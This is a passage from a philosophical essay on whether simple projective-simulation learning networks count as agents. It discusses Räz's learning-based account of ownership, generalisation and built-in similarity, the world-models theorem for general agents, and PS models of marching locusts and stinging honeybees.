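This result looks strange when weights are restored from a backup. In the replay experiment, a researcher restores the defender's saved weights after every move. If typing in a set of numbers makes them the engineer's, the defender stops owning its weights the first time the researcher restores them. Räz would presumably say that the defender still owns them because they come from its own earlier learning. But the copy's weights come from that same learning. The only difference is that it took place in another machine, and it is hard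 to see why that should decide whether the copy acts when it moves.

### A defender made by lightning

In a 1987 thought experiment, Donald Davidson imagined a being that behaves as he does but has learned nothing. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson's body and by coincidence turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson denied that Swampman recognises anyone or means anything by his words, because Swampman has never met these people or learned these words.

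In the toy version, a fault in the computer's memory happens to set a defender's weights to 10 and 1. Räz would presumably attribute the defender's moves to chance, and Dretske would presumably say that what the arrows indicate doesn't explain them. But chance plays a different role here than in the random model, where it picks every move. In the faulty defender, chance set the weights once, and since then they have favoured the correct move just as a trained defender's weights do. Unlike the boy with the strings, the past accident is not a rival controller of the defender's present moves.

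The cases differ in two respects that Räz's argument tends to run together:

| System | Acquired its present responses by its own learning | Can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Trained PS defender | yes | yes |
| Trained defender with frozen weights | yes | no |
| New defender with copied weights | no | yes |
| Defender with weights set by accident | no | yes |
| Animal with only inborn behaviour | no | no |

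Räz and Dretske hold that history matters, so they should deny that the copied and accidental defenders act until these have had some experience of their own. On most of the other views, only present organisation matters, so Swampman could in principle count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues look at what a system does, Heyes and Dickinson at how its beliefs and desires combine, Barandiaran and colleagues at whether it maintains itself, and Burge at whether the whole organism coordinates its behaviour. For Kenton and colleagues, whether history matters depends on whether they include the creation process.

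The copied defender is a good reason to judge agency by a system's present organisation rather than its history. The copy's history helps explain why it has its weights and who deserves the credit when it blocks an attack, but it seems irrelevant to whether the copy is acting now. Räz's requirement is more plausible as a claim about the capacity to learn, and even then it holds only for some systems. A spider may have other claims to agency, such as its ability to correct a slipping step. The PS defender has nothing at stake, keeps no record of what its moves lead to and can't correct a move halfway, so only its capacity to learn gives it a stronger claim to agency than a thermostat has, and the copy has that capacity as fully as the original.

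## Whether generalisation makes a difference in kind

In the never-ending-colour game, the basic PS model can never use what it has learned, and Räz concludes that generalisation separates agents from non-agents in this game. This could mean that generalisation makes a system a different kind of thing, or only that the game suits the system that generalises and not the basic model.

### When the colours come back

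Suppose the game has four directions and a limited number of colours, all equally common. With ten colours there are 40 coloured arrows, and the basic model treats each one as a separate input. The model needs an average of four showings to get a given arrow right for the first time, which takes 160 rounds. With 1,000 colours it takes 16,000 rounds, and with a million colours 16 million. Without damping, the model still approaches full success in all of these games, and learning becomes impossible only if no colour ever returns.

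Nobody could tell these games apart over a short run. With a million colours, the chance that any coloured arrow appears twice in the first 1,000 rounds is about 12 per cent. Damping can also leave the model guessing even when colours do recur. If γ is 0.02, a link's excess weight halves every 34 rounds, but with 1,000 colours a given arrow returns only about once in 4,000 rounds. By then the model has lost practically everything it learned about that arrow.

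Räz recognises that his result depends on the game, and calls the basic model a "potential agent" because a slight change would enable it to act. The random model is not a potential agent, since no change to the game would make it learn.

### Having agency and using it

The phrase "potential agent" could describe two different conditions. Suppose two undamped basic defenders play the never-ending-colour game with red left out. One is untrained, and the other already has 100 blocks against red arrows in each of the four directions. Both guess in every round, so their moves don't show which one was trained. But if a red arrow did appear, the trained defender would respond correctly about 97 per cent of the time and the untrained one 25 per cent. Aristotle made a similar distinction between someone who could learn grammar and someone who knows it but isn't using it.

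On Räz's account, the trained defender owns its responses to red arrows because it learned them, and it still has them. The game prevents it from using its agency but doesn't take it away. The untrained defender is more like the newborn child in his account, who is not yet an agent but can become one. So surroundings can prevent a system from acquiring or exercising agency, but a change in surroundings doesn't by itself give a system agency or remove it.

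This also helps with his argument that a system too slow for its changing surroundings cannot act, which he credits to a 2014 paper by Paparo and colleagues on quantum versions of projective simulation. The games described so far pause while the defender works out its move, so speed makes no difference in them. His example of a model 300 times slower than normal makes sense if the arrows change their meaning after the time a normal model needs for 250 rounds, because the slow model would not have finished its first move by then.

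Räz judges the slow model more harshly than the basic model in the colour game. But a slight change would enable the slow model to act too, if its surroundings paused for it or changed less often. If being a slight change away from acting makes the basic model a potential agent, it should make the slow model one too. In his conclusion, Räz makes a weaker claim that seems right, connecting speed with a model's "ability to actualize its agency".

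Speed is also a matter of degree. If the attacker waits for each reply, a model ten times slower than normal still completes 25 rounds before the arrows change. Each arrow appears about 12 times in those rounds, which is enough on average for nine blocks and a 91 per cent chance of success. The quantum version can cut a deliberation of 10,000 steps to roughly 100. Faster hardware could help an agent keep up, but it would be odd if it alone could turn a non-agent into an agent.

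### Who decides which inputs are alike

The generalising system does well only because it receives each arrow as a colour and a direction. Räz concedes that the system cannot form its own categories, and that somebody has to give it the ability to tell which inputs belong to which category. Melnikov and colleagues consider this natural when the categories come from separate sensors, as they might in a robot.

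In two papers that Briegel co-wrote, the physicists disagree about how significant this is. Melnikov and colleagues describe their procedure as requiring "no explicit prior knowledge", but Eva and colleagues object that its rules "implicitly encode a priori knowledge" about how inputs divide into features.

Changing the features shows how much depends on this knowledge. In the game with two directions, suppose the colours are numbered in order of appearance. An arrow is "plain" if it has an odd-numbered colour and points right, or an even-numbered colour and points left. All other arrows are "crossed". Anyone who knows an arrow's colour and whether it is plain can work out its direction, so describing an arrow by its colour and whether it is plain or crossed gives exactly the same information as describing it by its colour and direction.

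With the new pair of features, the generalising system creates a node for plain arrows and one for crossed arrows, but none for right arrows. Half of all plain arrows point right and half point left, so whatever the system learns at the "plain" node is correct half the time. Its long-run success rate falls from 62.5 per cent to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The learning rule, the rewards and the information are unchanged, so if generalisation determines whether this system is a candidate agent, the designer's choice of features does too.

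### Why experience alone favours no generalisation

Whether right arrows really are alike, and plain arrows are not, may depend on which properties count. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that similarity means very little until someone specifies the respect in which things are similar, because any two things share some properties. The physicist Satosi Watanabe had already given this idea mathematical form in 1969, in what he called the theorem of the ugly duckling. If all possible properties count equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

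Four arrows are enough to check this. Let red be colour 1 and green colour 2, and let any group of arrows count as a property. There are 16 such groups, including the empty one. A red right arrow and a green right arrow belong together in exactly four of them:

- right arrows
- right arrows and the red left arrow
- right arrows and the green left arrow
- all arrows

A red right arrow and a green left arrow, which share neither colour nor direction, also belong together in exactly four groups. These are the pair alone (the plain arrows), the pair with either one of the other two arrows, and all four arrows. By this count every pair is equally similar. Some pairs are more alike than others only if some properties matter more, and the system's designers decided which ones do. The generalising network has no node for the plain arrows. Of the 15 groups with at least one member, it has a node for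 nine: each arrow by itself, the two colours, the two directions, and all four arrows.

The rewards can't settle the matter either. Suppose the system has learned the correct response to three of the four arrows and now sees the fourth for the first time:

| Arrow | Correct move if direction decides | Correct move if only a red right arrow calls for "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Red right | right | right |
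| Red left | left | left |
| Green left | left | left |
| Green right (new) | right | left |

Both rules fit everything the system has experienced, but they disagree about the new arrow. Of the 16 ways to assign a correct move to four arrows, only these two fit the first three. If both are equally likely, every method of predicting the fourth move is right half the time. David Wolpert proved general results of this kind, called "no free lunch" theorems, in the 1990s. Averaged over all possible rules, no learning method does better than any other on inputs it has not seen. The rule about direction looks simpler only to someone who already describes arrows by direction.

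Eva and colleagues cite a related 2018 result by Locatello and colleagues. A system that receives only unlabelled data can't separate the independent factors behind those data unless someone builds in assumptions about both the model and the data.

Like the PS network, animals don't work out from nothing which things are alike. They inherit their senses and much of what they treat as similar. If an agent had to work out every similarity for itself, there would be no agents. But the need for built-in similarities does limit what generalisation can contribute to Räz's argument. He holds that learning is what makes a mechanism the system's own. Some of any system's generalising, however, has to be there at the start, like the wiring in the hard-wired model.

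### A defender that cannot see colour

Suppose the designer removes the basic model's colour sensor and puts it back in the never-ending-colour game. It now receives only directions, so with four directions it has just four inputs, and each of them returns about every four rounds. It has no wildcard nodes. After *k* blocks against an arrow, its chance of responding correctly to the next arrow in that direction is

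(1 + *k*) ÷ (4 + *k*)

After nine blocks this is 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Without damping it approaches 100 per cent, which agrees with Melnikov and colleagues' general result that an undamped model reaches the best possible policy in games of this type.

After one block against an arrow, the colour-blind model has a 40 per cent chance of blocking the next one, while the generalising system in its standard form never gets above 37.5 per cent. With *n* directions, the colour-blind model's chance after one block is 2/(*n* + 1), which is higher than the generalising system's long-run rate whenever *n* is at least 2. The colour-blind model also learns sooner, needing 16 rounds on average for its first block against a given arrow, whereas the generalising system needs about 120 rounds to find the path through the direction node. Letting the generalising system vote over many walks closes most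 of the gap in success, but it still does not overtake the colour-blind model.

So the basic model needed to reuse what it had learned, and a less informative sensor makes that possible without wildcard nodes. Giving the model less information improved its play and, by Räz's standard, also turned a system that produces only random outputs into a candidate agent.

The colour-blind model responds to a purple arrow as it learned to respond to red ones, so a defender of generalisation could answer that it generalises too. Judged by its behaviour alone, it does. But the network receives the same input for both colours, so it never has to connect a new input with old ones. The designer made the colours equivalent by choosing a sensor that doesn't detect colour. If that counts as generalisation, even a thermostat generalises, and generalisation no longer sets the wildcard system apart.

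The wildcard system does have an advantage, because it can change which feature it relies on. If the rewards began to depend on colour, as they do in the traffic-light example, the colour-blind model could do no better than guess. Generalising with wildcard nodes therefore lets a system use its experience in more games. This is a difference of degree, since each further feature the system can use or ignore adds more games.

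### A network that forms its own categories

In their 2022 study, Eva and colleagues tried to remove the need for supplied features. Their environment contains 27 objects, one for each combination of mass, electric charge and size, each of which has three possible values. The learning system receives only an object's number, from 1 to 27. It then chooses one of six experiments and predicts which of three outcomes will follow. Two experiments depend on mass, two on charge and two on size. For example, an object's mass determines the reading on a scale and how the object moves when something hits it. For each object, six of the 18 possible predictions are correct, so a random guess succeeds one time in three.

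The network has a middle layer of nine nodes between the 27 objects and the 18 predictions. Each middle node is linked to every object and every prediction. The middle nodes have no meaning at first. The learning rule is the usual one, except that once the system is confident about an experiment with a given object, it rejects further predictions about that experiment and tries others. Eva and colleagues call this "boredom". Without it, the system could keep collecting rewards for the same safe prediction.

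After five million rounds, the middle nodes had largely formed three groups of three, one group for each hidden property. Each node in a group stood for one value of that property, such as "heavy". The rewards alone produced this grouping, because the same predictions about the scale and the collision earn rewards for all objects of the same mass.

To test whether these categories were useful, Eva and colleagues withheld all feedback on one combination of object and experiment. Suppose the system has learned from the collision that object 5 is heavy, but has never had feedback on weighing it. Its walks from object 5 often go to the "heavy" node, and other heavy objects have already strengthened the link from that node to a high reading on the scale, so the system can predict the reading correctly. Across 20 simulated systems, the success rate on the withheld combination was 69 per cent, with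 a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, while systems without a middle layer stayed at one third.

Memorising is quicker than learning to generalise in this way if every combination that matters will recur. Systems without the middle layer reached a success rate of about 90 per cent on familiar combinations within 10,000 rounds, while those with it trained for five million rounds.

The study answers part of the objection about supplied categories. Nobody told the system that objects 5 and 12 are both heavy, or that mass exists. By Räz's test of ownership, these categories more plausibly belong to the system than wildcard nodes do, because they consist of learned weights.

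But the designers still provided a good deal. They set the number of middle nodes at nine, the number of hidden values. Eva and colleagues report that too few nodes seriously hinder concept formation, while too many slow learning only slightly. The designers also arranged the experiments so that more than one depends on each property. If only one experiment depended on mass, a "heavy" node would just repeat that experiment's result. And the no-free-lunch argument still applies, since the same network would predict the scale reading wrongly in a world where weighing and collisions were unrelated.

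The objects also have to recur. A 28th object would begin with equal links to all nine middle nodes, so the system could only guess about it. In the never-ending-colour game, if every coloured arrow were represented by a new number, the network's moves would not depend on the arrow's direction, and its success rate would stay at 1/*n*, the same as the basic model's. The network can apply what it has learned to a new combination of familiar things, but Räz's game requires a response to something entirely new, and for that a system needs some information about what the new thing is like.

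### Neither enough nor always needed

Generalisation alone doesn't make a system an agent. If someone hangs weights of 1, 2 and 4 kilograms on a spring and draws a straight line through the measurements, the line also gives the stretch for 3 kilograms. An image classifier similarly labels photographs it has never processed. It is much more complicated than the line, but it still only predicts and doesn't act.

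Nor is success with new inputs a sign of agency. A hard-wired defender that ignores colour and follows the arrow makes the correct move in every round of the never-ending-colour game:

| System, with four directions | Does it have wildcard nodes? | Can it use what it learned about an arrow's direction? | Long-run success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model that sees colour | no | no | 25% |
| Generalising system, without voting | yes | yes, in some rounds | 37.5% |
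| Colour-blind basic model, undamped | no | yes | approaches 100% |
| Hard-wired to follow direction | no | it has learned nothing | 100% |

When inputs recur, a system can learn without generalising, as the basic model does in the invasion game. Räz doesn't deny this. He claims only that in one game, generalisation makes the difference between two systems that both learn.

Even there, the colour-blind model shows that the difference in kind doesn't depend on generalisation. It seems to be between a system whose learning can affect what it does later and one whose learning can't. Generalisation lets learning have this effect in some games, but a coarser sensor or a world that repeats itself can too.

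### New inputs and new goals

The generalising system handles new inputs, but it is still rewarded for the same thing. A person can also take on a new goal and often pursue it successfully without further practice. The word "generalisation" covers both abilities, although they have different requirements.

The difference appears if the invasion game also has a lamp that shows whether the defender should block the attacker or let him through. There are four combinations of arrow and lamp. Suppose a generalising system has learned three of them and is then given the fourth, a right arrow with the lamp for "let him through". Neither the node for right arrows nor the node for "let him through" helps, because the correct move for a right arrow reverses with the goal, and the correct move for letting him through reverses with the arrow. The system does no better than guess. Someone who knew where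 the attacker was about to go, and where each move leads, could immediately choose the right move for either goal.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a system with enough competence of this kind must contain such knowledge. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The surroundings have a finite number of states, and the system can observe the current one completely.
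- Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time.
- The system has at least two possible actions. It receives a goal along with its observations, and it always chooses the same action for the same goal and history.
- A goal consists of steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*.
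- For every goal up to that depth, the system succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible system would.

Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state. If *n* is greater than 1, the system's choices determine an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a step to the right on an icy floor succeeds three times in four. For a system with a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.065. With a depth of 2, it is at most 0.65, a bound too loose to be useful. Even a system that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must encode an accurate model if it does so for deep enough goals. At a depth of 1,001, such a system's error is at most about 0.061.

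In the proof, the system chooses between two goals that it can't achieve together. One goal is to step right on the ice 100 times and succeed at most *k* times, and the other is to succeed more than *k* times. The system's first action commits it to one of them. An ideal system switches from the second goal to the first when *k* reaches about 75, because from then on "at most *k*" is the more likely result. An observer can infer the 0.75 probability of success from the switching point without looking inside the system.

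Richens and colleagues also tested the method on simulated systems in an environment with 20 states and five actions. All the systems failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The average error in the recovered model still shrank with depth at about the rate given by the formula.

### Why the theorem does not reach the defender

If the defender has a goal at all, it is only to block the attacker, and its next move determines whether it succeeds. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about systems with only immediate goals of this kind, which they call "myopic". A system can pursue all such goals as well as possible without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities in its surroundings. For example, always going right at a right arrow is the defender's best policy whether going right blocks the attacker 51 per cent of the time or every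 time.

The grid-world maze takes at least 14 moves, but "eventually reach the star" is a single goal with one step. Its depth is therefore 1, and here too the formula gives no useful limit on the error. A PS model can learn the way to the star without learning how to get anywhere else.

The defender's random choices don't exempt it from the theorem. The original theorem assumes a system that doesn't choose at random and that observes everything, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For systems that choose at random, the new result requires δ to be below one half. Some such limit is needed because a system that must commit to one of two goals, exactly one of which will succeed, can toss a coin and succeed half the time. That is at least half the best possible rate, so the system could achieve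 a δ of one half on these choices while knowing nothing. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, but the defender is still exempt because it lacks varied goals.

The theorem shows what follows if a system can achieve many complex goals. People who disagree about minimal agency dispute whether an agent has to be that versatile, so the theorem can't show that minimal agents need a model of the world. Richens and colleagues also say their proof establishes that a model is encoded in the system's choices, but not that the system uses it to plan. Even a system that meets all their conditions might not work out the results of its actions before it acts.

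## What a toy model can show about real agents

If results about versatile systems don't apply to the defender, results about the defender may not apply to people, or even insects.

### The case against so thin a model

The designers of the PS defender choose what inputs it can receive, what it can do and what counts as success. A person guarding a door decides some of this for himself. He can suspect that the arrow is a trick, ask a colleague to watch the next door, or conclude that the job isn't worth doing. He acts for reasons he can state, makes plans for tomorrow and understands what a door is.

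Räz holds that any remaining reservations about the trained network are only a matter of degree. This is plausible for ownership, because the learned share of the weights can grow, but much less plausible for planning, because nothing in the basic network refers to a later round. Adding more arrows and moves would not change that. If plans and reasons are essential to human agency, enlarging the network does not bring it closer to being a human agent.

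Some results may also depend on arbitrary choices. For example, how soon the network's outputs become actions on Räz's account depends on the starting weights, which the designer could have set to some number *w* other than 1. Without damping, the share of an arrow's total weight that comes from experience is then *k*/(2*w* + *k*) after *k* blocks.

| Starting weight | Learned share after one block | Learned share after nine blocks | Chance of the right move after nine blocks |
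|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 33% | 82% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 4% | 52% |

How quickly the network's responses become its own is therefore an artefact of the starting weight, but the learned share rises with every block whatever that weight is. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins recommended sorting results this way, by building several models with different simplifications and trusting what they have in common. However, the models may share a result only because they share an assumption. In every version of the invasion game, for example, the experimenter decides what earns a reward, which is why self-maintenance theorists deny that the reward is the system's own.

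### Emotion, memory and reflection

The vocabulary of the PS papers can make the network seem richer than it is. Briegel and De las Cuevas call the reward tags on the links "emotion" tags and draw them as smiling or frowning faces. They also call it "reflection" when the network restarts a walk that has taken a badly tagged link.

Briegel and De las Cuevas also call the network an "episodic memory", a term psychologists use for memory of particular past events, such as last year's birthday party. They compare a clip to a fragment of a film, and their formal definition allows a clip to contain a whole sequence of inputs and actions, but in their examples each clip is a single input or output. The weights don't preserve particular events either. An undamped defender with nine blocks against each arrow could have made those blocks in 48,620 different orders, all of which leave the same four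 weights.

In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that a programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" assumes what he still has to show. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understands something.

Briegel and De las Cuevas use "emotion" for one bit stored per link, and "reflection" for drawing again if that bit is wrong. A system that does this does better than one that draws only once. Described with the psychological terms, the result sounds like a discovery about minds. Without them, the result and the formula for the improvement are the same, but nobody would take them as evidence of emotion. The terms are openly defined and don't affect the mathematics, but they are misleading when an argument about agency relies on an ordinary meaning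 that the definition doesn't support.

Räz chooses his words more carefully, and part of his argument can be restated in neutral terms as the claim that past rewards changed the numbers that now determine the odds. But this doesn't settle whether the numbers belong to the system, so the premise that learning confers ownership needs support that doesn't depend on word choice.

### Räz's defence of modelling

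Räz warns against carelessly generalising from simple artificial models to human agents. Ideally, he says, cognitive scientists and psychologists would test the hypotheses drawn from a model. But he thinks models can do some things that philosophers' usual examples can't.

Philosophers of action typically imagine a single action and ask whether the agent was in control, which leaves out learning. Räz suspects this is why they have paid too little attention to the connection between learning and agency. With the network, researchers can follow the whole learning process and repeat it in different environments.

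Räz also contrasts building an agent with taking control away from one. In a famous example from 1969, Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to do something and will step in if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones does it of his own accord, so Black never acts. Jones seems responsible, even though he could not have done otherwise. The example removes an adult's alternatives to examine what control he has left. It can't show how he came to have any control, because he has it when the story begins. Räz instead starts with a system that has no control and adds learning to it.

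Finally, Räz thinks a model lets us watch control pass from the designers to the system. He notes that Dennett, who does not object to determinism, describes a similar gradual transfer in artificial agents.

The first two points are good reasons to use the model. The network makes it easy to ask what happens if an engineer copies the weights or an experimenter reverses the arrows, and these cases have exposed gaps in Räz's account. The claim that we can watch control pass is weaker. We can only watch a weight rise from 1 to 10, and two people could agree about every number in the network and still disagree about who controls it. To conclude that control has passed, we have to assume that learned weights belong to the system, which the model was supposed to help establish.

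Making the model more realistic would also make it harder to inspect. Räz sees this danger and doesn't want to hide the simple model's shortcomings by making its workings incomprehensible. A network with something like human reasons might be so complicated that its learning would be little easier to follow than a child's.

### What one example can prove

How much the thinness of the model matters depends on which of these claims it is meant to support:

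- A partly random system can be an agent.
- Every agent must have learned.
- Real agents work in roughly this way.

A single example can show that something is possible. One right-angled triangle proves that triangles can have right angles, even if few do. Müller and Briegel use projective simulation in this way when they defend free agency against the replay argument. Their example doesn't have to resemble a human being, so its simplicity is not in itself an objection.

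The network can serve as an example of an agent only if everyone agrees that it is one. Someone who thinks that a random draw can never be an agent's own doing will accept every fact about the network and still deny that it acts. For that person, the network shows only that an undetermined output can still depend reliably on what a system has experienced. This removes one of the reasons, though not all of them, for thinking that agency and chance exclude each other.

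Examples cannot prove that learning is necessary for agency. Even if the trained defender is an agent and the random and hard-wired models are not, some other system that never learned may be one. A model can only provide possible counterexamples to the claim, as the copied defender does, or help make the claim more exact. The never-ending-colour game made it more exact by showing that what a system learns must be able to affect its later outputs.

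The claim that real agents work like the network needs data. Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann explain why in *Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018), where they distinguish toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from those that stand alone. A model of the sun with a single planet leaves out nearly everything in the solar system, but it belongs to Newtonian mechanics, which we can use to estimate how much error the omissions introduce. Such a model can help us understand how a phenomenon actually comes about, whereas a model that stands alone usually shows only how it could come about.

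Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is of this second sort. Households on a grid move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and sharply divided districts can form even when every household would be content in a mixed one. This shows that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, but it doesn't show that any particular city became divided this way.

The PS defender is also not part of a well-confirmed theory of agency, since there is none. Its learning rule resembles Thorndike's Law of Effect, but the evidence for that law concerns how responses change, not when they become actions. Without further data, the defender can at most show how a simple system could become an agent.

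### Marching locusts

A few young locusts in a ring-shaped arena walk in both directions without any order, while a larger number all walk the same way round. The whole group occasionally reverses direction, and this happens less often as the crowd gets denser.

Ried, Müller and Briegel (2019), in *Modelling collective motion based on the principle of agency*, reproduced this pattern with a group of basic PS networks. The simulated locusts move around a ring of 80 places, one place per step, and each detects others up to five places away. Each locust's input is the number of neighbours going its way minus the number going the other way, limited to the range −2 to 2, so there are five possible inputs. It can carry on or turn round, and it earns a reward if it then moves in the same direction as most of its neighbours.

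They first switched learning off and set the weights by hand. With these weights, a locust followed a majority of two or more 31 times in 32 and a majority of one 16 times in 17. If its neighbours were evenly split, it chose at random. Ten such locusts moved in disorder. Forty marched together but sometimes reversed direction, and seventy kept the same direction for long periods.

Then Ried and colleagues let the networks learn, starting from equal weights and with damping of 0.002. The locusts learned to follow the majority within a few hundred steps, and the same patterns appeared at the same group sizes. But unlike under the rule set by hand, the locusts stayed with a majority more reliably than they turned round to join one. A locust that marches with the crowd rarely meets a majority going the other way, so the link for turning round is rarely rewarded and damping keeps it weak.

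The model matches real locusts only qualitatively. Ried and colleagues compared their networks with curves that Dyson and colleagues had obtained by fitting another model to laboratory data, not with the tracks of individual animals. In both sets of curves, disorder is stable when there are few locusts, while larger groups settle close to full alignment in one direction or the other. But in Dyson's results, the random fluctuations of an evenly divided group grow roughly in proportion to its size, while in the PS model they hardly change. Ried and colleagues suspect that the two models measure time differently, but they found no other data that could settle this.

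The simulated locusts also never stop walking. Ariel, Ophir and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Pause-and-Go Motion Is Instrumental to the Formation and Maintenance of Swarms*, studied small groups in the laboratory and in simulations, and concluded that pausing and setting off again is central to how these swarms form. In a preprint of the locust study, Ried, Müller and Briegel (2017) note that a model with pauses, unlike their own, predicts that disorder can remain stable even in dense groups. They say that pauses would be easy to add.

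The model also needs damping to match real locusts at low density. Without it, the learned responses become almost certain, and even ten locusts march in one direction for long periods. Ried and colleagues argue that fixed responses are unwise in real surroundings, where predators, for example, can learn to anticipate them, and that damping is a compact way to include such factors. This is reasonable, but the parameter called "forgetting" then stands for something that has little to do with memory.

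Rewarding each locust for moving with its neighbours also comes close to building the result into the model. Ried and colleagues admit that their approach moves some of the assumptions into the reward, but they think assuming why an animal responds is more enlightening than assuming how. They propose more realistic survival tasks as the next step.

### Stinging honeybees

A honeybee's stinger carries an alarm scent that makes other bees more likely to sting. In *Honeybee communication during collective defence is shaped by predation*, López-Incera, Nouvian and colleagues (2021) measured this effect before modelling it. They tested 756 bees, each placed alone in front of a rotating leather-covered dummy that carried up to seven freshly pulled stingers. About 20 per cent of the bees stung the dummy when it carried no stingers, and about 60 per cent did when it carried seven.

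To reach higher concentrations, the experimenters used a synthetic form of the scent's main ingredient. Stinging increased up to a 25 per cent solution and then declined. The evidence for the decline is weaker than for the increase, and the paper gives inconsistent numbers of bees. The methods section gives 384, while a figure caption gives 72 for each of eight concentrations, which would total 576. The test for the decline compares two concentrations with 96 bees in all, which fits the smaller total.

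The model colony usually has 100 identical bees, which decide one after another whether to sting. Each sting adds one unit of scent. A bee's input is either the strength of the scent, in nine levels, or a visual signal that the predator is leaving. In most simulations, the predator kills one bee per step until it has been stung a certain number of times, between 16 and 40. The reward depends on how many bees are still alive at the end, and it changes the weights that all the bees share.

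Here "learning" stands for natural selection over many generations, and damping stands for imperfect selection. The same rule that describes one defender's practice in the invasion game now describes the evolution of a population, so the equation alone doesn't determine which process it models.

López-Incera and colleagues varied the conditions to see which would produce the measured curve. When 30 or 60 per cent of alarms were false, the simulated bees became less likely to sting when there was no scent, but their highest chance of stinging stayed about the same. This gives the steep rise seen in the experiment. They offer two explanations for the decline at high concentrations. A strong scent may indicate that enough bees have already stung, or colonies may meet such concentrations so rarely that no special response has evolved.

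The second explanation shows how an artefact can arise. In the model, all weights start equal, so a bee has a one-half chance of stinging at any concentration for which selection has not yet changed the weights. A simulated curve may therefore fall towards one half at concentrations where colonies have little experience. Real bees may not have the same baseline, so a similar shape in their data is weak evidence that the real decline has this cause.

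The model also reproduces a difference between subspecies. African honeybees are known for fierce attacks. In earlier experiments, their hybrid descendants, Africanized bees, responded more strongly to low concentrations of the scent than European bees did. López-Incera and colleagues gave their "African" colonies fewer false alarms (30 per cent instead of 60) and predators that could withstand up to 70 stings instead of 25. These colonies evolved a stronger response to weak scent and kept stinging over a wider range of concentrations.

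However, López-Incera and colleagues chose these settings to represent an existing hypothesis about predators in Africa, and they found no field measurements of predation rates to check it. So the result shows that such a difference in predators would be enough to produce the difference in behaviour, but not that it actually did. The model predicts that African bees should go on stinging at concentrations where European bees hold back, and testing this could provide evidence for or against the hypothesis.

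It is also unclear whether the network describes any single bee, because the experimenters tested each bee only once. If 60 per cent of bees sting in front of seven stingers, each bee may have a 60 per cent chance of stinging, or 60 per cent of the bees may always sting and the rest never. López-Incera and colleagues accept that in the second case the network would describe an "average bee", and they suggest testing the same bees repeatedly. A bee that stings the dummy leaves its stinger in the leather, so experimenters could retest only the bees that held back. If the first test had no lasting effect, about 60 per cent of these should sting the second time if every bee has the same chance of stinging, and none should if some bees always sting and the rest never do.

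Bees in a real colony differ from one another. *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence*, a later review, describes how a few guards can rouse hundreds of other defenders. López-Incera and colleagues say a later model could include such differences.

### Does matching behaviour show agency?

In the locust study, the simulated locusts that learned their weights are candidate agents by Räz's standard, while those with weights set by hand are not. Yet the two groups march in practically the same way. We therefore can't use data about marching groups to determine which kind of simulated locust is the better model, or whether real locusts are agents in his sense.

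The marching can be explained without learning. *A Locust-Inspired Model of Collective Marching on Rings* uses simple simulated locusts on circular tracks and proves that all those on the same track end up going the same way. If the locusts also have a small chance of moving erratically, they all end up going the same way across every track. Ried and colleagues themselves propose asking whether models with fixed rules can explain a swarm's behaviour or whether the individuals must be able to learn. By that test, marching gives no reason to treat a locust as an agent.

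This insensitivity to detail is a strength in research on collective motion in general, where it is useful to know that many different individual rules lead to the same pattern. Ariel and Ayali (2015), in *Locust Collective Motion and Its Modeling*, distinguish such research, which uses locusts as an example, from research that tries to explain locusts themselves. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that some very simple models explain a pattern because one can show that the details they omit make no difference to it. But if whether the rules are learned or fixed is one of those details, the pattern can't be evidence about learning.

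Moreover, neither study models learning by an individual animal. In the 2017 preprint, Ried and colleagues wrote that animals as simple as locusts are better described as automata than as agents, because they change so little during their lives. The published version is more cautious. It cites evidence that locusts can learn about smells, but finds no strong evidence that they learn the responses that lead to swarming. The simulated locusts are "avatars" for whole populations that change by evolution.

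This is awkward for Räz, whose argument leaves evolution out. If evolution is like a designer, a locust's marching is not its own action, however well a learning model reproduces it. But if the locust owns its inherited responses, an individual can own a response it never learned. The simulations are compatible with both answers. In the preprint, Ried and colleagues say that agency returns on the longer time scale of evolution, but this would seem to make the agent a lineage of locusts rather than any animal in the arena.

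Experiments on individual animals would be more informative. Ried and colleagues suggest showing an animal the inputs that matter in the model and recording its responses. That would test the rule the animal follows, but not where the rule came from. To test whether a locust can learn the rule, an experimenter could feed the locust whenever it walks against the crowd and see whether it begins to do so more often. Even if it did, learning rules other than projective simulation could explain the change. *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents* (2020) accepts that other learning algorithms would also work, and recommends projective simulation because its workings are easy to interpret.

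If researchers found a locust whose responses changed after every reward exactly as the PS rule predicts, they would know how it learns, but not whether its movements were actions. That would still depend on the philosophical question of whether agency requires only learning, or also an expected outcome or something at stake for the animal. Dennett comes closest to treating prediction as the test of agency, but he means prediction that treats the animal as having beliefs and wants, whereas the PS rule predicts the locust's next move from ten weights.
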